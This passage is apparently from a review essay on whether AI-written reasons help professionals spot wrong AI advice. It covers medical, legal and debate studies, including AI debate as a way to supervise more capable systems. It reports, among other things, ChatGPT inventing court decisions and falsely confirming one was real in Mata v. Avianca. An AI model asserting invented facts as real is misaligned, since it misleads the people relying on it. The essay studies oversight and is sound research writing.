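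| Lay people, wrong advice accepted | 76% | 80% |

Reasons did not significantly improve accuracy, and the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice narrowed slightly in both groups. These rates overstate how far the AI misled people, because participants working without it made the same mistake in slightly more than half of the cases it got wrong. Highlighting the relevant words in the remark, instead of giving written reasons, had no significant effect on over-reliance or under-reliance.

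The tutors rejected more correct advice than the lay people, 20% compared with 13% across all conditions. Chen and colleagues describe the tutors as experts who lost accuracy by overruling good advice. But they were 22 years old on average and scored 70% without the AI, compared with 71% for the lay people. Their training had evidently given them no advantage at this task, so we can learn little from the experiment about how real expertise affects people's use of reasons.

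### Screening proposals for health projects

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 48 real entries to a global health competition run by MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. The 228 evaluators were 72 people whom the researchers classed as experts because of their ties to MIT Solve, and 156 volunteers from its wider community. They decided which entries should go on to the next round alone, with a recommendation from GPT-4, or with a recommendation and written reasons.

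Evaluators with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry. Reasons made no difference when GPT-4 recommended passing an entry, or rejecting it on an objective criterion. But when GPT-4 recommended rejection on a subjective criterion, evaluators followed its recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it gave reasons. Experts and volunteers responded similarly.

Objective criteria concern facts, which an evaluator can often look up in the application, while subjective criteria depend on opinion. The reasons therefore had the most influence where evaluators had the least to check them against. Comparing the two kinds of criteria gives better evidence than comparing separate experiments, because the evaluators, the entries and the AI were the same. However, if evaluators already followed nearly all the objective recommendations without reasons, adding reasons could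 not have made them follow many more.

Records of mouse movements give some further support. Evaluators who clicked more on the AI's objective reasons for rejection overruled it more often, especially when it gave an explanation. Checking the reasons may have led them to disagree, but evaluators who already disagreed may also have looked for grounds to overrule the AI.

The news article *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes a newer version of the research, which reports a more serious problem. In that version, the AI's reasons led evaluators to reject more entries that an independent panel would have advanced, "substantially increasing false negatives". The newer version attributes this to evaluators reading the AI's persuasive text instead of verifying its recommendation.

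*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an article on the blog of the technology consultancy Okoone, adds that the panel had four experts and that reasons also reduced the opposite error, advancing entries that the panel would have rejected. If so, the reasons mainly made evaluators stricter, just as explanations in other experiments made people more willing to accept advice. Stricter evaluation would hurt a competition that wants to find unusual ideas, but a fraud department might welcome it. Okoone also reports that evaluators agreed with the AI about 75% of the time with or without reasons, so the reasons seem to have changed which recommendations people followed more than how many.

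The size of the harm is unsettled. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reported that evaluators did better with AI than without it, whether or not the AI gave reasons. According to Wright, the newer version reports an improvement only for recommendations without reasons. In both versions, adding reasons did not improve decisions. The standard for a correct decision is also less firm than in fact-checking, because a rejection counted as wrong when the four experts disagreed with it.

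### How much the chance to check explains

All five experiments compared advice with and without reasons:

| Task | What the reader could check on the spot | Effect of adding reasons |
|---|---|---|
| News headlines | The logic of the argument | Wrong verdicts became more believable |
| Grades and incomes | The facts, but hardly their weight | People followed the AI more, with no gain in accuracy |
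| Health projects, subjective criteria | Little | People followed rejections more |
| Health projects, objective criteria | Facts in the application | No difference |
| Fact-checking | The AI's source documents | No significant difference |
| Tutors' praise | The tutor's full remark | People accepted more right and wrong advice |

Reasons generally had less influence where readers could check the premises, but the tutoring experiment was an exception. This may be because its participants could see what the tutor had said but still had to judge whether it was good enough. Even the two senior tutors who set the correct answers sometimes disagreed. Participants may also not have taken the time to check. They typically spent 10 to 12 seconds on a remark when they had written reasons to read, whereas the fact-checkers had up to five minutes for each claim.

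The experiments also differed in their AI models, kinds of participant and ways of rejecting advice, any of which could have contributed to the pattern. Researchers did not detect an effect in fact-checking or on the objective criteria for health projects, but this does not show that there was none. It is reasonable to think that access to the evidence limits the influence of bad reasons, but these experiments do not establish by how much.

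### Experts who could check the errors

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) studied how often experts catch errors they are able to check. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's score and reasons for each rating, said how much they agreed, and could revise their own score. The researchers had warned participants that the AI could be wrong, but had not told them that some of its scores had been replaced with planted errors.

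The analysis covered 26 planted errors, each at least two points away from the AI's original score. The researchers had excluded any error that an expert could not have verified from the video. Even so, the experts disagreed with only 44% of the planted scores, and they also disagreed with 10% of the AI's correct ones. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. The smaller errors, which are probably more common in practice, were harder to catch.

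The other 56% did not necessarily persuade the experts, because they include cases in which the experts neither agreed nor disagreed. The experts revised only 21% of their own ratings after seeing a planted error. They had already scored the video without the AI, and keeping that score was usually the right response to bad advice. Dong and colleagues report that 17% of the revised ratings moved towards the planted score and away from the correct one.

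The experts were almost as reluctant to change their scores when the AI was right, revising 17% of them. Their reluctance protected them from its errors but limited how much they could learn from it. Their average error on the unaltered scores still fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points, though some of that improvement may have come from considering each video a second time. Nobody rated the videos twice without the AI, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

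In one case, the AI's reasons exposed a mistake that all 12 experts had missed. The narrator of a biology video placed DNA replication in prophase I, an early stage of cell division, when it happens before division begins. The experts had accepted the narration as essentially correct, and one commented that they did not know enough to judge it. An expert could not settle the point from the video alone, but the AI's objection was specific enough to look up in a textbook.

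## Which aids help people find the errors

The AI's objection to the biology video was useful because an expert could check it in a textbook, which takes far less effort than spotting the mistake unaided. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* argues more generally that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it makes the AI's answer easier to check than to work out.

### A maze and its solution

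The main example is a maze task in which a person has to say whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit, and an AI answers yes. Without an explanation, the person must either trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws its path, the person can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. This can take much less work than solving the maze, which may require trying a great many routes.

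Such checks have limits. If a drawn path crosses a wall, the maze may still have a solution, and an AI that says there is no solution has no path to draw. Fok and Weld also imagine a maze with three exits, where the person must find the nearest one. A path to one exit is little help, because the person still has to measure the other two. Much medical advice has the same problem, since a list of signs that fit melanoma does not tell the doctor how well they fit a harmless mole.

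Fok and Weld reviewed 29 published comparisons to see when people working with an AI's explanations beat both the person alone and the AI alone. In 24 of them, the explanation did not let people check the answer. People failed to beat both in 21 of these, and in the other three they also beat both when shown only the AI's answer and its confidence. In the remaining five, which included a maze task and trivia questions, people could check the answer and did beat both. Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed checking when they already knew the results, so this is weaker support than a prediction made in advance.

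Even a poor AI is useful if people can check its answers easily and reliably. Fok and Weld describe a person who can label 80% of images correctly and an AI that labels only 10% correctly, but whose correct labels the person can recognize. The person keeps those labels and does the other 90% of the images alone, so together they reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%.

Aids differ in how much they reduce the effort of checking. An opposing argument or a warning light shows users where to look, while short steps and sourced claims make each check smaller. In mathematics, software can do almost all of the checking. Making users stop and think may make them more willing to check, though it doesn't make checking easier.

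### Two AIs that argue for opposite answers

Goldman's novice could learn something by watching one expert rebut another, but decision support usually has no second system to challenge the first. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge, who may know much less than either, picks the more convincing side. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie.

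Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge can question the AI. Ordinary decision support that gives a justification is closer to consultancy than to debate.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested both procedures on 507 people recruited online. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that few lay people know much about. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. People who think no such aircraft ever existed will tend to choose the wrong answer, and Carro and colleagues made sure about half of the judges began with a false general belief of this kind. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 did all the arguing,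 in three turns of up to 100 words.

| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, majority vote of a small group | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate significantly improved accuracy, but consultancy did not. Because the debaters disagreed, people could not score well just by accepting whatever the AI said, so the result reflects how well they could tell right answers from wrong ones.

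The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because a judge choosing between two answers at random would be right 50% of the time. The percentages fit 38 right answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after it. If 92 judges guessed at random, 53 or more would be right about 9% of the time. The judges also started well below 50%, so a debate that only confused them into guessing would have raised their accuracy by almost nine points. The consultancy group started at about 50% and could not have gained in this way. Afterwards, the two groups differed by about nine points, which could easily be chance in groups of this size.

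The judges' confidence gave some indication of whether they were right. After reading a debate on the question, judges were right 61.3% of the time overall, and 75.0% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. They were that confident in only 27.6% of judgements. A clinic could in principle act on those confident judgements and send the other cases to a specialist.

Votes did better than individuals, although Carro and colleagues calculated them from judgements they had already collected, not from a separate experiment. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before people talked and 62.2% afterwards. Collecting several independent opinions is expensive, and a hospital with three doctors available for each case would need the software less.

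Earlier research gives another reason for caution about debate. Carro and colleagues report that debate beat consultancy when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. When judges had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently improve on letting them answer directly. Some of debate's advantage over consultancy may therefore have come from the passages that debaters quoted. Doctors might gain less from debate because they can already see the patient's record.

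### When a critic helps

A full debate may be unnecessary. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one AI proposed an answer and another agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker AI then judged whether the answer was right. The tasks were programming problems and visual logic puzzles with known correct answers. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

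The critic helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones rather than just more suspicious. In the other two combinations, the critic made no difference.

According to Elasky and colleagues, the critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge treated its objections as claims to check. For example, the critic might give a specific input on which a program would fail, and the judge could work through it. In the two combinations where the critic did not help, it was about as good as the judge. Once the critic had spoken, those judges also checked the answer less often, by tens of percentage points, and treated its disagreement as testimony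 rather than as a claim to check. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique gave most of the benefit.

Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, and no human judged the answers. If people behave similarly, a critic would be most useful to doctors working outside their specialty, provided its objections were specific enough to look up. But a doctor who knows little about the disease is also more likely to accept an objection without checking it. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier studies in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, though the critics sometimes invented problems.

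### A traffic light beside the advice

A warning light gives the user even less to read. The team that had earlier planted errors in ChatGPT's diagnoses tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two doctors trained in AI worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors.

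Half of the doctors also saw two cues. A notice at the top of the panel gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests. Each recommendation also had a numerical rating and a coloured light beside it, based on how confident three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, according to the trial's registry entry) were that the recommendation was right. The light was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green if it reached 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%, an average of 85% would produce a red light and 95% an orange one.

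Reviewers scored the doctors' diagnostic reasoning without knowing who had seen the cues. Doctors who had seen them scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is an average over all six cases, three of which had planted errors. If the whole gain came from those three, it was about 15 points in those cases. But the average does not show how much better the doctors became at rejecting wrong advice, or whether they also rejected more correct advice.

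The trial also tested the two cues together. The accuracy notice is the same for every case, so it cannot show which recommendation is wrong, although it may encourage doctors to check more carefully. Only the rating and its light can distinguish good recommendations from bad ones, and the three models make that distinction before the doctor reads anything.

So the doctors may have scored higher without becoming better judges of ChatGPT's reasons. A doctor could ignore the justification and distrust any recommendation with a red light. But rejecting ChatGPT's answer would not have been enough to score well, because the scores covered alternative diagnoses, the findings for and against each, and the next steps. The light did not show what was wrong or what the right diagnosis was. It probably helped doctors see when to think for themselves, which is valuable, but it did not make ChatGPT's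 reasoning easier to check.

Replacing the doctor's evaluation with a second machine's verdict can be reasonable. Fok and Weld think we should judge reliance by whether the machine was likely to do better than the person, not by how the case turned out. By that standard, a doctor can be right to follow a light that has proved accurate, even when it fails. If doctors rely on it this way, the hospital would need to test the light as thoroughly as the software it monitors, and could no longer count the doctor's agreement as an independent check.

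Planted errors may also make the light look better than it would be in practice. The researchers created the errors by altering ChatGPT's recommendations, and language models may recognise such errors more easily than their own. One of the three raters was GPT-5.1, and a model that makes a mistake when it writes a recommendation may well make it again when it rates one. The other two may miss some of the same errors. Goldman's formula implies that a second opinion adds nothing if it repeats the errors of the first.

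When the software is seldom wrong, most red lights could be false alarms, for the same reason that most of a doctor's own objections would be unjustified. Each false alarm takes only some of the doctor's time, but doctors who meet many of them may stop looking. A good test would include wrong recommendations with a green light, to see whether doctors still catch errors the light misses.

### Advice split into sourced claims

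Another approach leaves the checking to the user but divides it into small pieces. "Atomic fact-checking" splits a recommendation into its smallest claims and links each to a passage in a medical guideline. *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Adams, Marx and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 356 clinicians gave 7,476 ratings of their trust in cancer treatment recommendations. The share of clinicians who expressed trust rose from 26.9% to 66.5%. More traditional ways of making the AI transparent had smaller effects.

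This large rise in trust is not evidence that users got better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. More trust helps when a recommendation is right, but citations could also make a wrong recommendation more credible, and trusting it would be dangerous.

How much trust the method deserves depends partly on how well the software checks the claims. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Several members of the study's team also worked on the clinical trial. A language model writes an answer and splits it into claims, typically about seven. For each claim, the system retrieves the most relevant guideline passages, and the model classifies the claim as true or false. It rewrites those classified as false, checks them again up to three times and then revises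 the answer.

Vladika and colleagues compared the procedure's verdicts with those of medically trained reviewers. It caught 78% of the false claims in the questions used to develop it, but only 46% to 52% in three other sets of questions. It rarely rejected true claims, and when it called a claim false in those three sets, it was right at least 85% of the time. A warning is therefore worth taking seriously, but a claim without one may still be false. Even so, the procedure improved half of the answers about 40 real cancer cases and made three worse.

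Checking every claim perfectly would still miss some of the most important flaws. In the example of the harmless mole, every claim could pass and the advice would still be wrong. Splitting an argument into facts makes the facts easier to check, but it does not show how well they support the advice together or what the software left out.

An experiment with cited sources shows how this can mislead specialists. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. After each answer, the physicians saw the AI's answer and passages from guidelines and a textbook, with the relevant sentences highlighted. They judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

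The cases in which either the physician or the AI was right, but not both, show how they used the sources:

| | At least one passage seemed to support the AI | No passage seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: physicians adopted its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| AI wrong: physicians gave up their right answer | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

The sources were informative in these cases, as the AI's right answers seemed to have support 71% of the time and its wrong answers 48%. But once physicians thought a passage supported the AI, they followed wrong answers almost as readily as right ones. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer, and that physicians did not reliably notice the difference.

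The physicians gave up 17 right answers when the AI was wrong, but they also kept 61 wrong answers when it was right. The AI was right in about 87.5% of cases, so the physicians would have scored higher by accepting all of its answers. The 17 harmful changes still matter, because a hospital employs physicians partly to catch the AI's errors.

It is unclear how much the sources caused these results, because everyone saw them and there was no comparison with the AI's answer alone. Physicians also judged the passages after seeing that answer, and research on belief bias suggests that those who already found it convincing may have read the passages more generously. The most worrying figure, 65%, is based on only 23 decisions.

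### Plain steps and elaborate layouts

Citing sources helps people check facts. To help them check the logic of an argument, designers can choose a layout that makes each step easy to inspect. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, used six layouts to show 50 people GPT-5's reasoning about short problems in arithmetic, logic and factual research. Some of the reasoning contained one inserted error, and participants had to locate the error or say there was none.

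| Layout | Inserted errors located | False alarms on correct reasoning | Chosen as favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Ordered sub-problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| Most common of several attempts | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Direct answer, little reasoning | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| General template, then solution | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

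Readers of the plain text found almost every error and rarely objected to correct reasoning. They told the two apart more clearly than users of any other aid tested with people here. Participants did not consistently recognise this advantage. More of them preferred the layout that began with a plan, although they located only 57.1% of the errors with it. When asked which layout best supported critical evaluation, they most often chose ordered sub-problems, which had the highest rate of false alarms. A company that picks a layout by asking users what they like could therefore pick one that makes errors harder to find.

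The exact ranking is less certain. The study had 50 participants, and the result for plain text is consistent with readers locating 21 of 22 errors and raising two false alarms in 26 attempts. The result for ordered sub-problems is consistent with 19 of 21 errors and five false alarms in 24 attempts, so the two layouts differ by only a few judgements. The comparison was also uneven, because Lim and colleagues inserted errors into the factual problems in only two layouts, ordered sub-problems and templates. The 95.5% for plain text therefore comes entirely from arithmetic and logic problems, where readers had everything they needed to check a step.

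The problems were also short, at about four steps each, and participants knew to look for errors. These conditions are almost ideal by Fok and Weld's standard. Written reasoning had little or no such benefit for the students judging competition mathematics or the radiologists reading GPT-4's chain of thought. A plain layout can help readers spot a faulty calculation, but they still need medical knowledge to question a premise.

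### Making people think first

Another kind of aid, called cognitive forcing, makes users engage with a decision before they can accept the machine's answer. They may have to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it. In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that these designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people liked the most effective designs least. Over-reliance may fall because users accept less advice overall rather than because they get better at telling good advice from bad.

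Fok and Weld note that cognitive forcing takes users time and effort, and suggest that it may work better if the explanation is easy to check. They also describe a variant in which the AI presents evidence for and against several options without recommending one. Users then have no recommendation to defer to, but they still have to judge how much weight to give each piece of evidence.

Deciding first had little clear benefit in the dermatology experiment with lay people and primary care physicians. In the experiment with cited sources, every physician had to answer first and then assess each passage. They still gave up their right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where the AI was wrong and a passage seemed to support it. Having to look at the evidence did not help them when they misjudged what it proved.

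### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematicians can avoid nearly all of this checking. In a language such as Lean, a person or an AI writes the theorem and every step of its proof so precisely that a program can test each step against fixed rules of logic. If any step fails, the program rejects the proof, however fluent or confident it sounds. The reader does not have to follow the proof.

The reader still has to check the statement of the theorem, including its definitions and any assumptions, where mistakes can be subtle. In Lean, for example, 3 minus 5 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, because the natural numbers include no negative ones. A theorem about the difference between two numbers could therefore have a correct proof and still not mean what the reader thinks it means. But checking a statement of a few lines is much easier than checking a proof of several hundred pages.

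Nobody can yet check a whole clinical argument in this way. Fok and Weld draw on research about groups by Laughlin and Adamopoulos, who set out four conditions under which a person with the right answer can demonstrate it to others. The group must share a system of words or mathematics and have enough information to reach the answer within it. Members who could not find the answer must know enough to recognise it, and the person who has it must have the ability, motivation and time to explain it.

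Clinical arguments often fail the first two conditions. A program can apply the definition of a prime number, but "irregular border" has no equally exact definition, and specialists looking at the same photograph often disagree about which features matter. The available information may also be insufficient to determine the answer. Two moles can look the same and have the same recorded history even though only one is malignant. Telling them apart would require more evidence, such as a biopsy.

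Another difference is that a valid proof stays valid whatever else the reader learns, while a good argument for melanoma can become much weaker when the patient mentions that the mole has looked the same for thirty years. A program cannot confirm that such an argument is good by checking the argument alone, because the argument may leave out a fact like this.

Software can still check parts of a clinical argument. It can recalculate a dose from the patient's weight or look for a prescribed combination of drugs on a list of dangerous interactions. It could also check the calculation that raised the chance of melanoma from 1% to about 4% because a lesion was asymmetric. But it could not prove by logic alone that this increase, which came from one group of lesions, also holds for a small mole that a doctor already finds suspicious.

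## What is seen in real use, and what the law expects of the user

Most experiments so far used prepared cases, often with far more wrong advice than professionals would meet at work. Studies of real patients and real court filings avoid some of these problems. They can measure how often advice corrected a professional's mistake and how often it led them to abandon a right answer, but almost none can measure how much the machine's reasons contributed.

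### Broken bones in a children's emergency department

*Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* (Ziegner, Pape and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial software on 1,672 sets of X-rays from children who had come to a German hospital with injuries. Three trainee doctors read the images alongside the patient's history and committed to an answer. They then saw the software's findings and could give a second answer.

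The software led the doctors to change 4.1% of their diagnoses from wrong to right and 1.5% from right to wrong. Their accuracy rose from 87.5% to 90.1%, while the software alone scored 87%, so the two did better together than either did alone. The doctors corrected about a third of the mistakes they had made on their own.

This software draws a rectangle around a suspected fracture and adds a question mark if its confidence is low, but it gives no written reasons. The rectangle shows a doctor where to look, which makes the finding fairly easy to check, and 90% of the false alarms carried a question mark. Either feature could explain why the advice did more good than harm. But the doctors were never alerted to a fracture without a rectangle, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two features.

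Two of the three doctors became significantly less confident when the software led them from a right answer to a wrong one. A hospital could therefore ask for a second opinion whenever a doctor changes a diagnosis and is less confident in the new one.

The patients were real, but the doctors were rereading old images with no time limit and nobody waiting for treatment. In a separate set of 25 fractures of the radial condyle, a part of the elbow, the software missed eight. Doctors can easily overlook this injury, and a missed one can cause lasting damage and lead to a lawsuit. When the software misses a fracture, it draws no rectangle, so a doctor who is reassured by this has no stated reason to examine.

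### Written advice in Kenyan clinics

The best evidence on written advice comes from Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and can diagnose and prescribe independently. In 2024 Penda added a tool called AI Consult to its electronic records. A clinician could press a button to send the notes to GPT-4o, which returned several paragraphs of feedback on diagnosis, tests and treatment.

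Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had a panel of doctors review 1,469 of these exchanges. The doctors compared the clinician's notes before and after the advice and judged whether the advice was safe. They found harmful recommendations in 115 cases (7.8%).

| | Followed, at least in part | Not followed |
|---|---|---|
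| Harmful advice | 67 | 48 |
| Helpful advice about a risk in the clinician's own notes | 118 | 362 |

The clinicians followed 58% of the harmful advice. Agweyu and colleagues report that the clinicians followed 22% of the helpful advice, although the counts in the table give 25%. Either way, the clinicians seem to have done worse than people who accept advice at random.

Part of this gap may have a less alarming explanation. To follow helpful advice about a risk, clinicians had to change what they had written, and in 62% of all cases they changed nothing. Much of the harmful advice may have required no change. When the researchers reviewed the 37 most serious cases, they found that many involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already chosen. A clinician who ignored that advice would still have appeared to follow it. These cases would not count as over-reliance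 under the strict definition, which requires the user to give up a right answer.

The reviewers' judgements were also uncertain. One reviewer accounted for 10 of the 37 serious cases, and many of the 37 were matters of opinion. Still, some of the harm came from clinicians deferring to the AI. One followed a harmful recommendation and prescribed an inappropriate antibiotic.

Some of the model's mistakes were easy for the clinicians to recognise. It expanded "FGC", which meant "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It also treated an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, though this is normal at Nairobi's altitude. Anyone who had written the note or worked in the city could have corrected these errors without examining the model's reasoning.

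### When managers push clinicians to follow the advice

In 2025 Penda introduced a version that runs automatically. As the clinician fills in the record, the model returns a green, yellow or red signal, a reason for it and a suggested action. A red signal opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they can leave their decision unchanged.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared clinicians with and without AI Consult across 39,849 patient visits. Penda had assigned the clinicians to the two groups at random. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

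At first, the alerts had little effect. Penda also ran the model in the background for clinicians without access, so it could count how many of their visits would have ended with a red signal still in place. The share was similar in both groups, at 35% to 40%. Penda then made the system faster, coached clinicians and told each of them how they ranked against colleagues on leaving alerts unresolved. The share fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other group.

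The clinicians had received reasons from the start, so the reasons alone evidently did not persuade them to act. Some alerts had arrived too late to be useful, so the faster system may account for part of the improvement. But the ranking rewarded clinicians for clearing red signals whether or not they agreed with the signals. That may improve care when the signals are usually right, but it also makes it harder to regard the clinician as an independent check on the software.

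The signals were informative. The reviewers found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits that ended with a red signal for diagnosis, compared with 21% of those that ended with a green one. Clinicians who left a red signal in place were therefore judged right slightly more often than wrong, and a green signal did not guarantee a correct diagnosis. The reviewers agreed only modestly about what counted as an error.

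*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then reports a randomised trial of a nearly identical tool with 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the tool but was not statistically significant. The trial could not rule out a small benefit or a very small harm.

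A panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated the advice mostly or definitely safe in 918 cases and at least somewhat unsafe in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered their choice unjustified in 716 cases. At least 634 of these must have involved advice the panel had rated safe, so the main problem was probably that clinicians made too little use of good advice.

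That is under-reliance, which people worry about less than over-reliance. The sample contained too little bad advice to show whether the clinicians were good at spotting it. It also included only red alerts, so it provides no evidence about cases where the software gave a green signal to a mistake.

None of the Penda studies compared advice given with reasons to advice given without them. The randomised studies measured the effect of the whole tool, including its signals, its reasons and the way it interrupted the clinician. The earlier review had no comparison group. We can conclude that a system that gives reasons can reduce recorded errors, but not that reading the reasons reduced them.

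### Errors that leave no record

*From model failure to system harm* recommends separate counts of harmful advice, clinicians' use of it and its effects on patients. Follow-up reviews of the harmful advice in Penda's 2024 records found no patient harmed by it, but harm to patients is the hardest of the three to count.

When a clinician notices a mistake and overrules the software, the record shows a disagreement, but if the clinician accepts the mistake, the record looks the same as if the advice had been good. The mistake enters the statistics only if somebody later discovers it and connects it with the software. That may never happen, because many patients recover despite the wrong treatment and others go to a different clinic.

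Suppose that software gives wrong advice in 50 of 1,000 visits, and clinicians catch 20 of the errors. If the clinic later discovers only three of the other 30, it will know of 23 errors and believe that its staff caught 87% of the errors, when they caught only 40%. The fewer missed errors a clinic discovers, the more it will overestimate how often its clinicians catch them.

Korom and colleagues searched Penda's patient safety reports, which any member of staff can file, and found no case in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm. Staff usually file these reports after a patient has been harmed or nearly harmed, so an error that nobody suspects will not be reported. Penda also called patients after eight days, but had outcomes for only about 39% of the visits.

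Independent review of a random sample is a better method because it does not depend on complaints. However, the reviewers can judge only what the clinician wrote down. If the clinician never listened to a child's heart, the notes will not mention a murmur, and the reviewer may have no reason to suspect one.

Successes are easier to notice than failures. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a Nairobi clinical officer who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The officer credits AI Consult and says she would otherwise have missed it. She could confirm the problem with a stethoscope, which makes this kind of advice useful. If the tool had instead reassured a clinician about a child with the same defect, the family would have gone home and no one would have reported the case.

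### Invented cases in court

Lawyers cite earlier decisions to support their arguments, and language models sometimes invent decisions. Courts keep a better record of this kind of error because opposing lawyers have a reason to look for it. They and the judge can search for each cited decision.

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in 2023. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a serving cart had struck his knee, and Avianca argued that he had sued too late. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to find decisions that supported a longer deadline. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the document that cited them without reading any of the decisions.

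Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find several of the cases. The judge, P. Kevin Castel, ordered Mata's lawyers to produce them, and they filed texts that ChatGPT had written. One supposed decision began with a claim on behalf of a dead passenger and then turned into a complaint by a man who had missed his flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

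Schwartz could have checked each case within minutes by typing its name into a legal database. He had the skill to do this, but he said that he had not realised ChatGPT could make cases up. He did ask it whether one of them was real, and it replied that it was. By Goldman's reasoning, that reply was worthless because it came from the same source as the case itself. Schwartz also wanted the cases to be real, since they helped his client, and research on belief bias suggests that people look less closely at conclusions they welcome.

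The problem continued after the publicity. The researcher Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions dealing with material invented by AI had passed 500 entries by late 2025. Many of the entries involve people representing themselves. The database cannot show how often AI-assisted filings contain invented cases, because nobody counts the AI-assisted filings that contain none.

It also provides little evidence about subtler errors. A model may cite a real decision but misstate what the court held, or leave out a later decision that overturned it. The other side can find these errors too, but only by reading the cases. If neither side has the time or money to do so, the error may go unnoticed and influence the judge.

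These cases qualify the argument that an explanation is useful when people can verify it. A citation is about as easy to verify as any reason a machine can give, and professionals still failed to check. Making reasons easier to verify helps users catch errors only if they suspect there may be some.

### The American test for independent review

The US exemption for decision support dates from a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act. As Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, set out, software escapes regulation as a medical device only if it meets all four of these conditions:

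1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns and signals from devices that monitor the body.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
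4. Its purpose is to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they are not meant to rely primarily on it when deciding about a patient.

The fourth condition concerns what the developer intends the software to do. It does not require evidence that professionals who review the basis for a recommendation will notice when the recommendation is wrong.

The FDA published new guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. The guidance explains how the agency interprets the law, but it is not legally binding. The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by stating who should use the software, on which patients, and what information it needs. They should also explain in plain language how they built and tested it. For each patient, the software should display relevant details and point out missing or unexpected data.

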